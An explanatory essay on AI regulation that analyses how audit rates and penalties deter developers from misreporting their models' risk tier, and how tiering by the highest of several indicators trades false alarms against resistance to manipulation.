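Suppose a false claim to the lightest of three regimes is worth 16 to a developer, a false claim to the middle one is worth 8, and an honest report is worth nothing. With a penalty of 80, the regulator has to audit 20% of claims to the lightest regime and 10% of claims to the middle one. It never needs to audit a developer that asks for the strictest regime.

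If audits are expensive, a regulator may prefer to tolerate some lies rather than audit enough to make everyone report truthfully, but it probably should not do so for dangerous AI models. Das and colleagues show that, for any set of audit rates, people misreport when their honest report is worth less than the best available lie, and otherwise tell the truth. In their model, higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the regulator worse off.

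A regulator could also wait for the reports before deciding how much to audit. If it expected 10 developers in 100 to report a dangerous model and only two did, it could audit more of the rest. Under the assumptions of Das and colleagues, waiting is no better than announcing the audit rates beforehand. One assumption is that no single person's report noticeably changes the overall pattern. That is reasonable for benefit claims but not for an industry with a handful of leading developers, so the result may not apply to them.

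The regulator can also learn from earlier audits. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly gives a resource, such as computing time within a non-profit organisation, to one of several people. Each person reports how much the resource is worth to them. The planner can't charge people, fine them or take the resource back, but it can audit the recipient afterwards and treat a person less favourably in later rounds.

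With K people and T rounds, the planner's total loss from bad allocations stays within a limit that grows with K² and does not depend on T. The expected number of audits grows no faster than K³·log T, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles the bound.

This guarantee is impressive for a food bank that makes allocations every day, but of little help to an AI regulator. With five developers and 100 models, K³·log T is about 576, so even if the formula's unknown constant is 1, the guarantee would allow more audits than there are models. A bounded loss is also acceptable only if each mistake is small. Denying a developer favourable treatment in future does not undo a catastrophe, and a company that expects to fail may not care about losing it.

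Dai and colleagues also distinguish audits before an allocation from audits after it, a line of research that began with the economist Robert Townsend in 1979. A planner who audits before the allocation can withhold everything from a liar, but if the audit comes afterwards, the liar keeps the resource and the punishment is limited. The difference is especially large for an open-weight model, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

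### Tiers set by the highest of several indicators

Instead of relying on developers' reports, a regulator can look at several indicators and apply the strictest regime that any of them suggests. Toh and Jain would use four:

- capability, measured by training compute, general benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities;
- autonomy, on a scale from answering single questions to acquiring resources or launching other agents;
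- the consequences of failure in the domain where the system works;
- the declared use, together with evidence of safety.

Each of the four indicators corresponds to a tier, and the system is assigned the highest of the four. Training compute can raise a system's tier but not lower it, so a small model that does well on a test of weapons knowledge still goes in the top tier. A developer can't lower the tier by declaring a harmless purpose. If a system is offered for education but can act on its own for long periods, its autonomy score determines its tier.

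METR's template applies the same logic to when a developer must move from cheap tests to full evaluations. A developer can stay with cheap tests only while its models score below set limits on both general benchmarks and tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

Using the highest indicator catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. The next table adds more indicators to the 100-model example. Each is as accurate as the original, its errors are independent of the others', and a model flagged by any indicator gets the full test.

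| Number of indicators | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 12 | 148 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 22 | 131 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 31 | 141 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 39 | 154 |

Two indicators are best here. By the fourth, nearly all the dangerous models already have a flag, and the extra false alarms make the rule worse than using a single indicator. Requiring two flags before a full test is worse still, at 165, because it misses more than a third of the dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue and spending in this way for its higher tiers.

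A second indicator helps mainly by protecting against avoidance. When half of the dangerous models that a single indicator would have flagged avoid it, the total rises by 92, from 148 to 240. If developers manipulate one of two indicators just as successfully, the other still flags most of those models, and the total rises by only about 19, to 149.

In practice, the errors of different indicators are rarely independent. Large training runs, high spending and high benchmark scores tend to occur together, so adding a spending indicator to a compute threshold may flag few additional models. Adding an indicator for biological training data or the ability to act without supervision would probably flag more, because a small model can have either.
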